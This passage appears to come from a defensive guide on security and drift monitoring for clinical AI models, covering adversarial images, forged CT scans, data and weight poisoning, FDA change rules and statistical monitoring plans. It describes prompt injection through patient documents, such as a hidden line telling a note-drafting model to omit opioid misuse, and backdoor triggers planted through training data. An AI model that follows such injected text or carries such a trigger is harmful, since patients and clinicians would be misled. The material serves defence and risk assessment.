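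The substitute attacks in the table above favoured the attacker, because each substitute had the same architecture as its target. A real attacker would have to guess the architecture, but Finlayson and colleagues thought this would often be easy. Nearly all the most successful published models for medical images had started from one of a few publicly available networks.

An attacker who can send images to the real product and see its answers can use those answers to train a better substitute. Liu recounts an experiment in which Papernot and colleagues did this with a model they could reach only through an online interface, and more than 84% of their altered inputs fooled it. Liu adds that an altered image that has fooled the substitute is more likely than others to fool the target, so the attacker can discard the failures in private and try only the most promising images on the hospital's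 model. This leaves less for staff to find in the logs.

Attacks transfer less well between models that work in different ways. Zbrzezny and Grzybowski describe a study by Shah and colleagues, who altered retinal images to fool one neural network and then tried them on two other systems. The accuracy of a second neural network fell by 45%, while that of a hybrid system that looked for individual lesions fell by only 0.6%. It is therefore worth asking the manufacturer whether its model started from a public network, and whether anyone outside the company can submit unlimited images to it.

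### Forged images in storage or transit

An adversarial example fools the model but looks unaltered to a radiologist. In the example hospital, radiologists read every image, so the harm would usually be a delay. But an attacker who forges the medical content of an image can fool both the model and the radiologist.

*CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) showed how convincing such forgeries could be. The researchers trained one AI system to add lung tumours to CT scans and another to remove them. In each system, one neural network produced fake images and a second tried to spot them, so that the fakes improved. Both systems changed only a small cube of the scan and fitted it to the surrounding tissue.

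Three radiologists then diagnosed 100 scans, of which 70 were forgeries. They found cancer in 99% of the patients whose scans had an added tumour, and judged 94% of those with a removed tumour to be healthy. After the researchers told them about the tampering, they still misdiagnosed 60% of the added tumours and 87% of the removed ones. Removal may be harder to detect because it leaves nothing suspicious to examine. A leading lung-cancer screening model misdiagnosed every forged scan.

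The sample was only three people, and no real reading list is 70% fake. A radiologist in a hospital could also compare the scan with earlier ones and with the patient's symptoms. Even so, warning staff isn't enough protection. A better model wouldn't help either, because the screening model reported what the forged scans showed. The weakness is in the systems that carry and store the images.

Mirsky and colleagues tested those systems too, with a hospital's permission. They took 30 seconds to hide a small computer between a CT scanner and the PACS network, then intercepted an unencrypted scan of a medical dummy. Within ten minutes they had also collected the usernames and passwords of more than 27 staff members. They learned from further enquiries that hospitals commonly leave their internal imaging traffic unencrypted. This is partly because older scanners and databases can't handle encryption,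 so one legacy system can leave a new model open to attack.

Mirsky and colleagues ran the experiment in 2019, when they found 1,849 DICOM servers open to the internet through a quick search. In 2026, Yaben and colleagues still found thousands of exposed services.

Mirsky and colleagues list motives from insurance fraud to murder. Extortion may be the most realistic, since it resembles what ransomware gangs already do. The attacker alters a few scans and demands money to reveal which ones. The hospital using the X-ray tool takes about 6,000 images a month. If a blackmailer claimed to have altered ten images from one month, staff would have to distrust all 6,000 unless they could check each against a signed or fingerprinted original.

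### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning requires no access to the hospital at all, because the manufacturer delivers the fault with the model.

In *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024), researchers poisoned a publicly available clinical language model with altered text about breast cancer. In one example, the drug name Mesna replaced Tylenol. The poisoned models gave answers of similar quality to the clean model's, and the researchers found the two extremely difficult to tell apart with standard measures. They noted that an attacker could put such text online, where developers collect training data.

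Poisoning an imaging model is harder if the manufacturer gets its images directly from hospitals, but validation could miss it in the same way. Suppose an attacker taught the X-ray tool to overlook any collapsed lung on an image with a particular small mark. If none of the manufacturer's test images had the mark, measured sensitivity would still be 0.90 and the tool would pass. Models can also learn such cues without an attacker. Petersen and colleagues mention a melanoma system whose decisions depended partly on surgeons' ink marks on the skin. Because the test results may not reveal a problem, an assessor should ask where the training data came from, who could change them and who checked the labels.

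### Altered model files and vulnerable libraries

An attacker who can write to the model file doesn't need to poison the training data. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, changed 1.1% of a language model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The altered model repeated the false medical claims they had planted but performed about as well as before on other matters. A hospital that tested it with a few routine questions would probably not notice the change.

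An attacker could replace the model file on the hospital's server, in the manufacturer's update system or on a public website from which the developer downloaded a ready-made model. Some file formats can contain code that runs as soon as software opens the file, so a tampered model could give the attacker control of the whole server. Replacing the file is one of the easier attacks to detect, because a locked model's file should be identical from one release to the next and staff can compare its digital fingerprint with one from the manufacturer.

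The libraries that load and run neural networks have the same kinds of flaws as other software. An attacker can exploit them without knowing anything about medicine or machine learning. As with the DCMTK flaws, an attack might stop the tool from working, and it would then miss every case. These flaws therefore belong in the threat assessment, even though they have little to do with the model's accuracy.

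### Hidden instructions to language models

Unlike the X-ray tool, which only turns pixels into a score, a language model that drafts clinical notes follows instructions. It receives the developer's instructions and the patient's documents as one stream of text, so it can follow a sentence in a document as if it were an instruction, a problem called prompt injection. For example, a patient who wanted opioids might upload a letter with a hidden line telling the model to leave earlier misuse out of its summary. Models that accept images as well as text could also follow instructions written into a scan.

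This attack needs less access than any of the others, because hospitals routinely accept documents from patients and other clinics. The clinician who signs the note is the most likely to notice, but a missing fact is harder to spot than a wrong one. If no regulator has reviewed the tool, the hospital may be the only organisation that assesses the risk.

An attacker can also change the developer's instructions to the model, which users normally never see. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025), researchers tried this on OpenAI models using 1,200 patient notes. Their aim was to make the models argue against COVID-19 vaccination, prescribe ibuprofen more often and recommend a long list of unnecessary tests. They also retrained the models on malicious examples for the same purpose. A drug company would benefit from the extra prescriptions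 and a clinic from the extra tests, so the assessment should cover the tool's supplier as well as outside criminals.

### What locking a model changes

A locked model is a fixed target for attackers. If the manufacturer releases a new version every two years and an attacker needs three months to develop a working attack, it could remain useful for another 21 months. It would also work at every hospital using that version, since the model's parameters are the same everywhere. Hospital software can stay in use much longer than two years. Finlayson and colleagues note that in 2013 most US hospitals still used a system of disease codes published in 1978, although its replacement had come out in 1990.

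Frequent updates would offer only limited protection, because an attack often still works on the retrained model. Manufacturers can train a model to resist altered images, but this can make it worse at reading normal ones. The small study *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems* (Gerhart and Iyangar, 2025) reports a 58% reduction in successful attacks and a 12% loss of accuracy on unaltered images.

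On the other hand, nobody can poison a locked model after its release, because it no longer learns. An adaptive model that retrained on each hospital's images would be exposed for as long as it was in use. A locked model is exposed only while the manufacturer collects data and trains it, but the danger could return with the next version. If the manufacturer gathers images from its customers to train version 4 of the X-ray tool, someone who tampers with a customer's PACS today could affect every hospital that installs version 4.

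On balance, locking probably makes a clinical model safer from deliberate attack. Poisoning can spread one fault to every user, and the manufacturer may never find it. An altered image affects one patient at a time, and a radiologist may still read it correctly. This conclusion holds only while people read the images, because a permanent weakness to altered inputs would be much more serious in a model that acts without a clinician.

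### AI agents as security auditors

Few hospitals employ anyone who can test a model against these attacks. In *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, Eniolade (July 2026) examined whether AI agents could do it. Each agent received a trained model, patient data and a written audit plan, and had to write and run the tests itself. The tests covered altered inputs, how far patients' data lay from the model's decision boundary, how accurate the model's probabilities were, and whether an attacker could work out which patients were in the training data.

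Three AI models each made 18 attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 completed all of theirs correctly, while a 2024 version of GPT-4o completed 11. In most of its failures, GPT-4o ended the session without submitting a report. The 54 attempts cost about $47 in total, and Claude took roughly 25 minutes to audit all six clinical models in the study.

The agents had an easier job than a real auditor. The plan outlined each attack, so they didn't have to work out what to test. The clinical models were simple and used tables of numbers, and Eniolade notes that the tests would need changes to work on neural networks, such as those used for X-rays. The tests also left out poisoning and attacks that transfer from other kinds of model.

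The scoring is a bigger concern. It combines the four results into one number out of 100, with 35% of the weight on altered inputs. A model that failed that test completely but got perfect results on the other three would score 65, just enough to be rated "conditional" instead of "not recommended". Two of the clinical models got full marks for resisting altered inputs, but Eniolade could not determine whether they were robust or the attack was too weak. The scoring method comes from another paper by Eniolade that had not been peer reviewed.

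Despite these limits, the study suggests that basic tests no longer need a specialist for every step. A hospital could reasonably ask a manufacturer for such results, reported separately for each test. But attackers can use the same agents. In 2019, Finlayson and colleagues thought that modern software could fairly easily turn such attacks into a commodity, and the cost of skilled work has fallen a good deal since.

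### How likely are these attacks?

In 2019, Finlayson and colleagues wrote that advanced adversarial attacks had "yet to be found" in health care. The Berkman Klein Center, the Harvard institute where two of them worked, also said that year that such attacks had yet to make a significant impact outside research. Later publications mostly add experiments. Petersen and colleagues' 2022 list of notable failures of medical machine learning includes biased scores, exaggerated performance claims and models that did badly at new sites, but no attacks. In 2026, Eniolade wrote that the danger was "not hypothetical" and cited the 2019 article by Finlayson and colleagues in support.

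The lack of documented attacks is weak evidence that attacks don't happen. The changes are invisible, an attacker can choose borderline cases on which doctors already disagree, and few hospitals keep what they would need to prove that someone had altered an image. But without documented cases, nobody can reliably estimate the probability of an attack, and an assessment that gives a number should explain where it came from.

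Sceptics have a good argument that criminals can make money from hospitals in simpler ways than attacking the model, and already do. Preuveneers told Zorz that hospitals are a favourite target for ransomware because downtime is so costly. Someone with access to the PACS could encrypt every image and demand payment the same day, without studying the model. Even an attacker who wanted the X-ray tool to miss collapsed lungs could just crash it through a DCMTK flaw.

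The medical harm is also uncertain. According to Zbrzezny and Grzybowski, Ma and colleagues cautioned that attacks borrowed from research on ordinary photographs were not really "detrimental" in the medical sense. Most of these experiments involved no clinician, so a model's wrong answer would not necessarily have led to a wrong treatment.

Slee (2019), in *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, also objected that many supposed attacks look like the workarounds people use to correct a system's mistakes, and that the recommendations in the 2019 article might do more harm than good. One example in that article supports him. A doctor is certain that a patient needs a strong painkiller that an insurer's model will refuse, so she words the record to secure approval. Security staff could call this an attack, but it could also be the patient's only protection from a bad model. A control that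 stopped it would leave the model's mistake in place.

The argument from cost is convincing for criminals who want quick money from a hospital, but weaker for people who already handle the data and are paid according to the result. Finlayson and colleagues describe how US doctors and hospitals already choose billing codes to get claims past insurers' software, sometimes fraudulently and sometimes on the advice of a medical society. For these doctors and hospitals, altering an image would differ little from what they do now, whereas crashing the model would gain them nothing.

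The priorities therefore depend on how the model's output is used. For the X-ray tool, where radiologists read every image and no payment depends on the score, the hospital should deal first with software flaws and ransomware, then with access to the PACS, and then with invisible changes to images. If an insurer began to require the tool's alert before paying for a CT scan, altered images would move close to the top of the list, even though the software was the same. For a note-drafting tool, hidden instructions should rank high from the start, because anyone who can send the hospital a document can try them.

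## Watching for drift and telling it from attack

If the X-ray tool starts missing more collapsed lungs, the cause could be chance, drift or tampering. The hospital can ignore chance variation, but it has to report drift to the manufacturer and tampering to its security team. Staff can only tell these apart if they know how the tool normally performs, so they have to measure its performance from the first day.

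### Three kinds of drift

Drift can change a model's inputs (X), the frequency of the outcome it predicts (Y), or the relation between X and Y.

*Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of changed inputs. A model predicted which emergency patients were at high risk of admission, partly from their breathing rate and how they arrived. COVID-19 affected both, and the model's performance dropped. For the X-ray tool, a new scanner could change the inputs.

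A change in disease frequency can make a model look better or worse even though it works as before. Suppose the hospital opens a chest surgery ward and the number of collapsed lungs doubles from 4 to 8 in every 200 images. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the share of alerts that are correct rises from 16% to 27%. If the number instead fell from 4 to 2, the share would drop to 8%, and radiologists might well complain that the tool had got worse.

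In the third kind of drift, the relationship between the inputs and the outcome changes. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* describes a model trained before there was a COVID-19 vaccine to predict deaths from the disease. After vaccination became widespread, the model would dangerously overestimate the risk, because patients with the same inputs were now less likely to die.

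The remedy depends on the kind of drift. Staff may be able to correct a scanner's settings, and a change in how often the outcome occurs may only require a different threshold. A change in the relation between inputs and outcome usually requires a model update.

### The Epic sepsis model

A model can also perform badly at a hospital from the start. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). Its AUROC was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. It raised alerts for 18% of patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis.

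Part of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Epic used billing codes to define it, which the researchers considered imprecise. Results also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that results in outside tests ranged from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83.

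Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022, which hospitals can train on their own data, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version. But to catch 60% of cases, one health system needed a threshold of 14 out of 100 and another needed 37, so each had to measure the model on its own patients to find the right threshold. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

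Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating AI Adaptation*, found that models for collapsed lungs also vary between hospitals, losing up to 0.18 in AUROC at a new site. The manufacturer's published figures are therefore a poor baseline for detecting drift, and the hospital needs its own. Many hospitals probably don't have one, since Wong and colleagues wrote in 2026 that health systems commonly introduce sepsis prediction tools without validating them internally.

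### A monitoring plan

For each image, the X-ray tool should log the time, the machine and clinic that sent it, the model version, the threshold, the score, and a digital fingerprint of the image as it arrived. Staff later add the radiologist's finding and its date. They also need a separate record of changes, such as new scanners, software updates and new clinical guidelines, because they often can't explain a drop in performance without it.

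A plan for the tool could look like this:

| What to check | How often | When to act | Who acts first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images sent by the PACS against images scored | Hourly | A gap that lasts an hour | IT engineer |
| Fingerprint of the model file | Daily | Any difference | IT engineer, with the security team |
| Number of alerts | Daily | Fewer than 11 or more than 35 | Radiologist |
| Recent images and scores against a reference set | Every 20 days | p-value below 0.01 | Radiologist, with the scanner engineers |
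| Missed cases | At each confirmed case | Running total reaches 34 | Radiologist, who may suspend the tool |

Checking the number of daily alerts takes almost no effort. The tool raises an average of 23.2 alerts a day, with a standard deviation of about 4.2, and the limits are three standard deviations either side of the average. If the number of images is steady, the count will fall outside these limits by chance about once a year. A fall in specificity from 0.90 to 0.80 would raise the average to 42.8, so staff would probably notice on the first day. The same fall in sensitivity is more dangerous, but this check can't detect it because the average would drop only to 22.8.

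The plan should also name who has the authority to switch the model off, including at night. *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma* recounts that, during the pandemic, users had to switch off a widely used sepsis-alerting system that could not adapt to changing patient demographics.

Feng and colleagues want hospitals to set up dedicated teams for this work. A manufacturer working alone could use data from many hospitals, but it would be checking its own product. A hospital working alone can choose the measures that matter to its patients, but it has far fewer cases. Feng and colleagues expect the two to share the work, which seems right for a locked model, since the hospital sees the errors first and only the manufacturer can correct them. Doing its share would be hard for a small hospital without a statistician.

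### Comparing inputs

The quickest methods compare the model's recent inputs with earlier ones and need no diagnoses. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, used a test that works like this:

1. Choose a reference set of images from an earlier period, and a set of recent ones.
2. Use a neural network to reduce each image to a list of 512 numbers.
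3. Calculate how far apart the two sets are. The measure, called maximum mean discrepancy, compares averages in a way that also picks up differences in spread and shape.
4. Mix all the images, split them at random into two new sets, and calculate the distance again. Repeat this many times.

The p-value is the share of random splits that give a distance at least as large as the real one. If the p-value is very small, the recent images probably differ from the reference images. Staff can also run the test on the model's outputs, either alone or together with the images.

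Kore and colleagues tested drift detection on 239,235 chest X-rays taken by a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada, between 2016 and 2020. A model checked each image for 14 findings. The model's average AUROC barely changed when COVID-19 arrived, but a combined test on the images and the model's outputs detected both the arrival and the end of the first wave, though with a delay.

Kore and colleagues also created artificial drift by adding patients of one type. The combined test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but did not detect an increase in those over 65 until it reached 30%. They could not explain the difference, and they worry that such tests may protect some groups of patients less well than others. The test was also much less sensitive with fewer images. With 4,000 images in each set, it detected a 40% increase in male patients, but with 500 it did not detect even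 the largest increase they tried. The example hospital needs 20 days to collect 4,000 images, so the plan runs the test every 20 days.

It is unclear whether the COVID-19 result was a success or a false alarm, because the model's average performance hadn't dropped. An average over 14 findings can hide a change in one of them, and Kore and colleagues saw larger changes in individual findings. They recommend treating an alarm as a reason to measure performance again.

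*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) gives a strong reason not to go further than that. The researchers altered the internal numbers of two chest X-ray models in a way that left every output the same. A test on the internal numbers raised an alarm all six times, while a test on the outputs raised none. When they instead altered the images in 30 ways, the internal test raised an alarm 97% of the time and the output test 52%. Both models performed below the standard the researchers had set in advance, and the alterations were artificial, so these percentages don't carry over to a hospital. Still, the experiment shows that an alarm can occur when nothing has changed for patients.

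In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) looked for drift that does affect patients. They used the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals and a model that predicted death within two weeks. Their test compared the model's outputs, so it needed no diagnoses either. It detected differences between age groups and between types of hospital. A model trained at academic hospitals also worked at community hospitals, but the reverse was not true.

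It also detected changes in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests, BNP and D-dimer. The model's AUROC for patients with respiratory diseases fell by 0.12 after these changes. A switch to a more sensitive troponin test had no such effect, although it sounds like the bigger change. A hospital would have had trouble predicting which laboratory change mattered.

Subasri and colleagues then simulated daily monitoring with a 14-day window from March 2019 to August 2020. Comparing the pandemic as a whole with the period before it showed no drift, but the moving window detected some in April 2020, during the first wave. Retraining the model whenever the test raised an alarm worked better than retraining at fixed intervals. They report that retraining after alarms raised the AUROC by 0.44 over a locked model during the pandemic. This figure is hard to believe. The AUROC can't exceed 1, so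 the locked model would have scored at most 0.56, yet it had scored between 0.75 and 0.87 for the groups of diagnoses they describe. The result supports retraining after an alarm but isn't a reliable guide to the size of the benefit.

Comparing inputs cannot reveal a change in how they relate to outcomes. In the vaccination example, patients could look the same to the model while their risk of death fell. Staff can also miss a slow change if they always compare this month's inputs with those from a recent month, because the difference may never be large enough to trigger an alarm. A fixed reference set avoids this but raises alarms every winter, when more patients have chest infections.

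### Tracking calibration

A model is well calibrated if events happen as often as it predicts. To check this, staff group patients by predicted risk and, once the outcomes are known, compare the predicted and actual numbers of events in each group. Suppose a sepsis model gave 1,000 patients a risk of about 10%. If the model were well calibrated, staff should find about 100 cases, though the number would usually vary by chance between 81 and 119. If they found only 60, the model would be overestimating the risk.

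The X-ray tool's score may not be a probability, so a score of 0.62 doesn't necessarily mean a 62% chance of a collapsed lung. Staff can still use the method by recording what share of images in each score range turned out to show a collapsed lung, and checking whether that share changes.

Checking calibration can reveal a change in disease frequency or in the relation between inputs and outcome, but not which of the two has happened. A useless model can also be well calibrated. If 7% of patients develop sepsis, a model that gives everyone a 7% risk is well calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whom to treat. Errors in different groups can also cancel out, for example if the model overestimates the risk for young patients and underestimates it for old ones.

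### Counting missed cases

The most direct method is to count the model's errors. Suppose the hospital wants to know whether the X-ray tool's sensitivity has fallen from 0.90 to 0.80. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. The number of confirmed cases it needs is approximately:

n = (1.645 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.84 × √(0.80 × 0.20))² ÷ (0.90 − 0.80)² ≈ 69

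The 1.645 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Among 69 collapsed lungs, the tool should miss about 7 if its sensitivity is still 0.90 and about 14 if it has fallen to 0.80. A sensible rule is to raise the alarm at 12 misses. This gives a 4% chance of a false alarm and a 75% chance of detecting the fall, close to what the hospital asked for. The rates don't match exactly because misses come in whole numbers.

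Collecting 69 cases at 4 a day takes about 17 days, plus the time needed to confirm the diagnoses. In those 17 days, the tool would miss about 7 more patients than it should, or about 10 more if confirmation took another week. Detecting a fall in specificity from 0.90 to 0.80 also takes 69 images, but these are images of healthy patients, which the hospital collects in less than nine hours.

This calculation assumes that sensitivity fell before the first of the 69 cases. In practice it may fall halfway through, so that good and bad results mix and the test misses the change. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart avoids this by updating after every case. For the X-ray tool, it could work as follows:

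- Start at zero.
- Add 6 for every collapsed lung that the tool misses, and subtract 1 for every one that it detects.
- If the total falls below zero, reset it to zero.
- Raise the alarm when the total reaches 34.

With these numbers, the total tends to fall while sensitivity is 0.90 and to rise if it is 0.80. A false alarm occurs about once in 1,500 cases, or roughly once a year. The chart takes an average of 70 cases, about 18 days, to detect a drop to 0.80. It detects larger drops faster and would detect a drop to 0.50 in about 14 cases, or less than four days.

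The chart works well only for falls in sensitivity of about the size it was designed to detect. If sensitivity settled at 0.87, the total would still tend to fall, so an alarm could take months. The chart also treats all patients alike, and it depends completely on knowing which patients had the disease.

### Late and missing diagnoses

For some models, the true outcome arrives too late to be of much use, so Feng and colleagues suggest watching an earlier one. For a model that predicts 30-day survival, staff could track how well it predicts 5-day survival. A false alarm does little harm here, so the substitute doesn't have to meet the standards of a clinical trial.

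Missing diagnoses are a bigger problem for the X-ray tool. If radiologists checked only the images with an alert, the hospital would never find the cases the tool missed, and measured sensitivity would be 100%. In the example hospital, radiologists read every image. If they stopped, staff could check a random sample of the images without an alert, but only about one in 440 would show a collapsed lung, so staff would have to read thousands to get a usable estimate of sensitivity.

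Kore and colleagues point out that a test sample can also go out of date. Suppose the tool's sensitivity is 0.95 on X-rays taken standing up and 0.70 on X-rays taken in bed. On a test sample with 80% standing cases, its sensitivity is 0.90. If the hospital later takes half its X-rays in bed, real sensitivity falls to 0.825, but the old sample still gives 0.90. Staff can compare inputs to see when they need to draw a new sample.

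Large hospitals can use software to extract diagnoses from radiologists' reports, as Kore and colleagues did. That software can drift too, for example when radiologists change how they write.

### When clinicians act on the alert

Some alerts change the outcome the model predicted. Feng and colleagues use the example of a model that warns of a sudden drop in blood pressure. If nurses give fluids and the drop never comes, the model may have been wrong or the treatment may have worked.

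Suppose 100 patients would have a drop without treatment, and the model flags 80 of them. Staff treat all 80, and the treatment works for half. The drop then happens in 40 flagged patients and 20 unflagged ones, so sensitivity appears to be 0.67 instead of 0.80. The 40 patients the treatment protected count as false alerts. Feng and colleagues note that a more effective model will appear to get worse faster.

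A model can also predict accurately while doing harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* analyses this case mathematically. If doctors withheld a treatment from patients whom a model rated unlikely to survive, some might die for lack of it. Their deaths would count as correct predictions, so a hospital that tracked only accuracy would not detect the harm.

Alerts can distort the diagnoses too. The 2026 study of Epic's model counted patients as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered both antibiotics and a culture. An alert that prompted those orders could therefore help a patient meet the definition, and so be counted as correct. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new version arrived, so a large effect is unlikely.

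The cleanest solution is to withhold the alerts for a random group of patients and compare them with the rest, but that is hard to justify when an alert might save a life. Statistical corrections are available, but they require strong assumptions to hold throughout the monitoring period. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* describes four situations of increasing difficulty. In the easiest, the hospital introduces a new treatment together with the model. In the hardest, the standard of care also changes, so some patients get the treatment for reasons unrelated to the alert.

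The X-ray tool mostly avoids this problem, because the lung has already collapsed when the scanner takes the image. But a radiologist who has seen an alert may be more likely to report a collapsed lung. The hospital can check for this by having a second radiologist read some images without seeing the alerts.

### Drift or attack?

Once the charts show that something has changed, staff have to find the cause. Some signs point towards drift and others towards an attack:

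| Sign | More typical of drift | More typical of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | Gradual, or on the date of a known change | Sudden, with no known change |
| Patients affected | Everyone on one scanner or ward, or in one age group | One person, or the patients of one clinic |
| Scores | Many move a little | A few move a lot |
| Direction of errors | Benefits nobody in particular | Benefits someone |
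| Image the tool received | Matches the scanner's original | May differ from the original |
| Model file | Matches the manufacturer's fingerprint | May not match |

The first four signs are only hints, because drift can be sudden, as when a scanner gets new software overnight, and an attacker can increase the number of altered images gradually. The last two signs are better evidence because they don't depend on a pattern.

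An investigator could start by comparing the model file with the manufacturer's fingerprint, then run some stored images through the tool again. Any difference in the scores means the software or its settings have changed. Next, the investigator compares the images the tool received with the originals on the scanner. If these checks find nothing, the investigator should sort the misses by scanner, clinic and date and compare them with the diary of changes.

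Poisoned training data would pass all the checks on files and images, and so would an image that someone altered before the scanner stored it. Staff might find the poisoning only by noticing that the missed cases have something in common, such as a small mark.

All this assumes that monitoring raised an alarm, which a small targeted attack may never cause. Average performance changes only in proportion to the share of cases the attacker affects. An attacker who suppressed one true alert a week would lower the X-ray tool's sensitivity from 0.90 to about 0.86. By the same formula as before, the hospital would need about 480 confirmed cases to detect that drop. Collecting them would take 17 weeks, and 17 patients would have lost their alert by then. The number of cases needed is inversely proportional to the square of the change, so one suppressed alert a month would take nearly six years to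 detect. The CUSUM chart does no better, because its total still tends to fall at a sensitivity of 0.86.

A forged image is even harder to detect this way. If the radiologist believes it, the hospital records the tool's answer as correct.

Counting each sender's alerts separately helps reveal some attacks. Suppose a clinic sends 10 of the 200 daily images and alters two healthy ones each day so that it can bill for CT scans. The hospital's total rises from 23 alerts a day to 25, well within the limits. The clinic's own total rises from about 6 to 15 in a five-day week, which is easy to notice. Staff should compare each clinic with its own past, because some clinics have sicker patients than others.

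Twenty separate charts, each with one false alarm a year, would give staff twenty investigations a year, so for the X-ray tool it makes sense to chart only the senders who could profit from an alert. No chart will help against an attack on a single patient, and the hospital has to rely on checking that images are genuine.

When the cause stays unclear, the hospital should keep the logs and the original images and have the security team examine them before anyone retrains the model. Otherwise the manufacturer might mistake an attack for drift and train the next version on the altered images.

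## Deciding whether a change needs a new regulatory review

Once a manufacturer has a fix for a security flaw or for drift, it has to decide whether it can release the fix after its own testing or must first have the changed product re-certified, meaning reviewed again by a regulator. In both the United States and the European Union, manufacturers have to test security patches and keep records of them, but they can usually release one without a new submission if the clinical output stays the same. The common claim that every security patch needs re-certification is therefore wrong. Retraining a model is more likely to need a review, even when the purpose is to make the model more secure.

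### The US rule

Nearly all the clinical models on the FDA's list came through the 510(k) route, so the rule on changing a 510(k) device covers most of them. Under that rule, 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3), a manufacturer must submit a new 510(k) before it sells a device with a major change in its intended use, or with any change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device".

FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) explains how to apply the words "major" and "significant." In it, the agency admits that manufacturers and its own staff have sometimes interpreted them differently. The document was still listed as final guidance on FDA's website in June 2026.

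The rule covers improvements as well as harm. If the manufacturer retrained the X-ray tool and its sensitivity rose from 0.90 to 0.95, that would be a significant effect. Because the rule applies to any change that "could" have a significant effect, a manufacturer whose assessment finds that possibility has to submit, even if every later test goes well. If the assessment found no need for a submission but a test then gives an unexpected result, the manufacturer has to reconsider.

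The manufacturer itself decides whether a change needs a new review and keeps its reasons on file. FDA inspectors can ask for the file, but a hospital sees only what the manufacturer agrees to share. This process is quick, but the company that would pay for a submission also judges whether one is needed.

The FDA requires manufacturers to compare each new version with the last one the agency cleared, not with the version just before it. This makes it harder to avoid review by splitting a large change into small ones. Suppose five updates to the X-ray tool each lower its sensitivity by 0.005. Each drop is small, but together they take sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.875, and the example hospital would miss about 37 more collapsed lungs a year than with the cleared version.

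### The FDA's four questions

The guidance contains a flowchart for deciding whether a software change needs a new 510(k). In simplified form, it runs like this:

1. Is the only purpose to strengthen cybersecurity, and does the change leave everything else as it was? If so, record the decision and stop.
2. Does the change only bring the device back to the specification of the last cleared version? If so, record the decision and stop.
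3. Does the change create or alter a risk of significant harm that the cleared version doesn't already control, or does it require a new or altered safeguard against such harm? If so, submit a new 510(k).
4. Could the change significantly affect clinical functions or performance directly tied to the intended use? If so, submit a new 510(k). If not, record the decision.

The FDA treats these outcomes as likely rather than certain, and encourages manufacturers to ask the office that cleared the device about doubtful cases.

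For most ordinary patches, the manufacturer only has to answer the first question. In one of the FDA's examples, a manufacturer finds a vulnerability during routine security work and changes the software solely to remove it. In another, a manufacturer encrypts a configuration file and adds a passcode and a timeout for remote users. Neither change needs a new 510(k), because the manufacturer's analysis found no other effect on the device. If the manufacturer finds any other effect, even an unintended one, it has to continue with the remaining questions.

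The second question deals with ordinary bugs. The FDA gives the example of laboratory software that cut specimen numbers short at an invalid character. It turned "12345%678" into "12345", which could have linked a result to the wrong patient. The specification already covered such characters, so the fix needed no new 510(k), even though the bug was dangerous. In another example, a badly worded requirement caused the error. The fix added a database that wasn't in the original design, so the manufacturer had to go on to the questions about risk.

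The argument for classifying retraining for drift as a return to specification is weak when the model is locked. If a new scanner has lowered the X-ray tool's sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.80, the software still works exactly as it did when the FDA cleared it, and only the images have changed. Retraining could bring the sensitivity back to 0.90, but it would replace the cleared parameters with new ones, which may do worse on images that the old version handled well. This is an interpretation, because the FDA gives no example about drift, but a manufacturer that relied on the opposite one would be taking a considerable risk.

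In the third question, significant harm means death, permanent impairment or an injury that needs professional medical treatment. A missed collapsed lung can cause all three, so the answer for the X-ray tool depends on whether the change creates a new way to fail and whether existing safeguards cover it. Suppose a new image library can't open files from an old portable scanner. If the tool gives those images a score of zero, radiologists may think it found nothing wrong. An existing safeguard that marks every unreadable image as "not analysed" would show them that the tool produced no result.

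Manufacturers often rate a risk by multiplying its severity by its probability. The FDA considers this unsuitable for many software faults because they are systematic, so the usual statistical methods can't estimate the probability of a failure. Where nobody can estimate the probability of harm, the assessment should rest on severity alone. For a tool that looks for a life-threatening condition, this makes a submission more likely for many borderline changes.

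The FDA explains its rule on safeguards with the example of a surgical robot that stops when its position sensors disagree by more than a set amount. Unnecessary stops were distracting surgeons. In one version of the example, the manufacturer lets the instrument move further before the robot stops. This change needs a new 510(k), even though the manufacturer's own analysis found the extra movement safe. In another version, the manufacturer calculates the movement more accurately and keeps the original limit, so it can go on to the last question.

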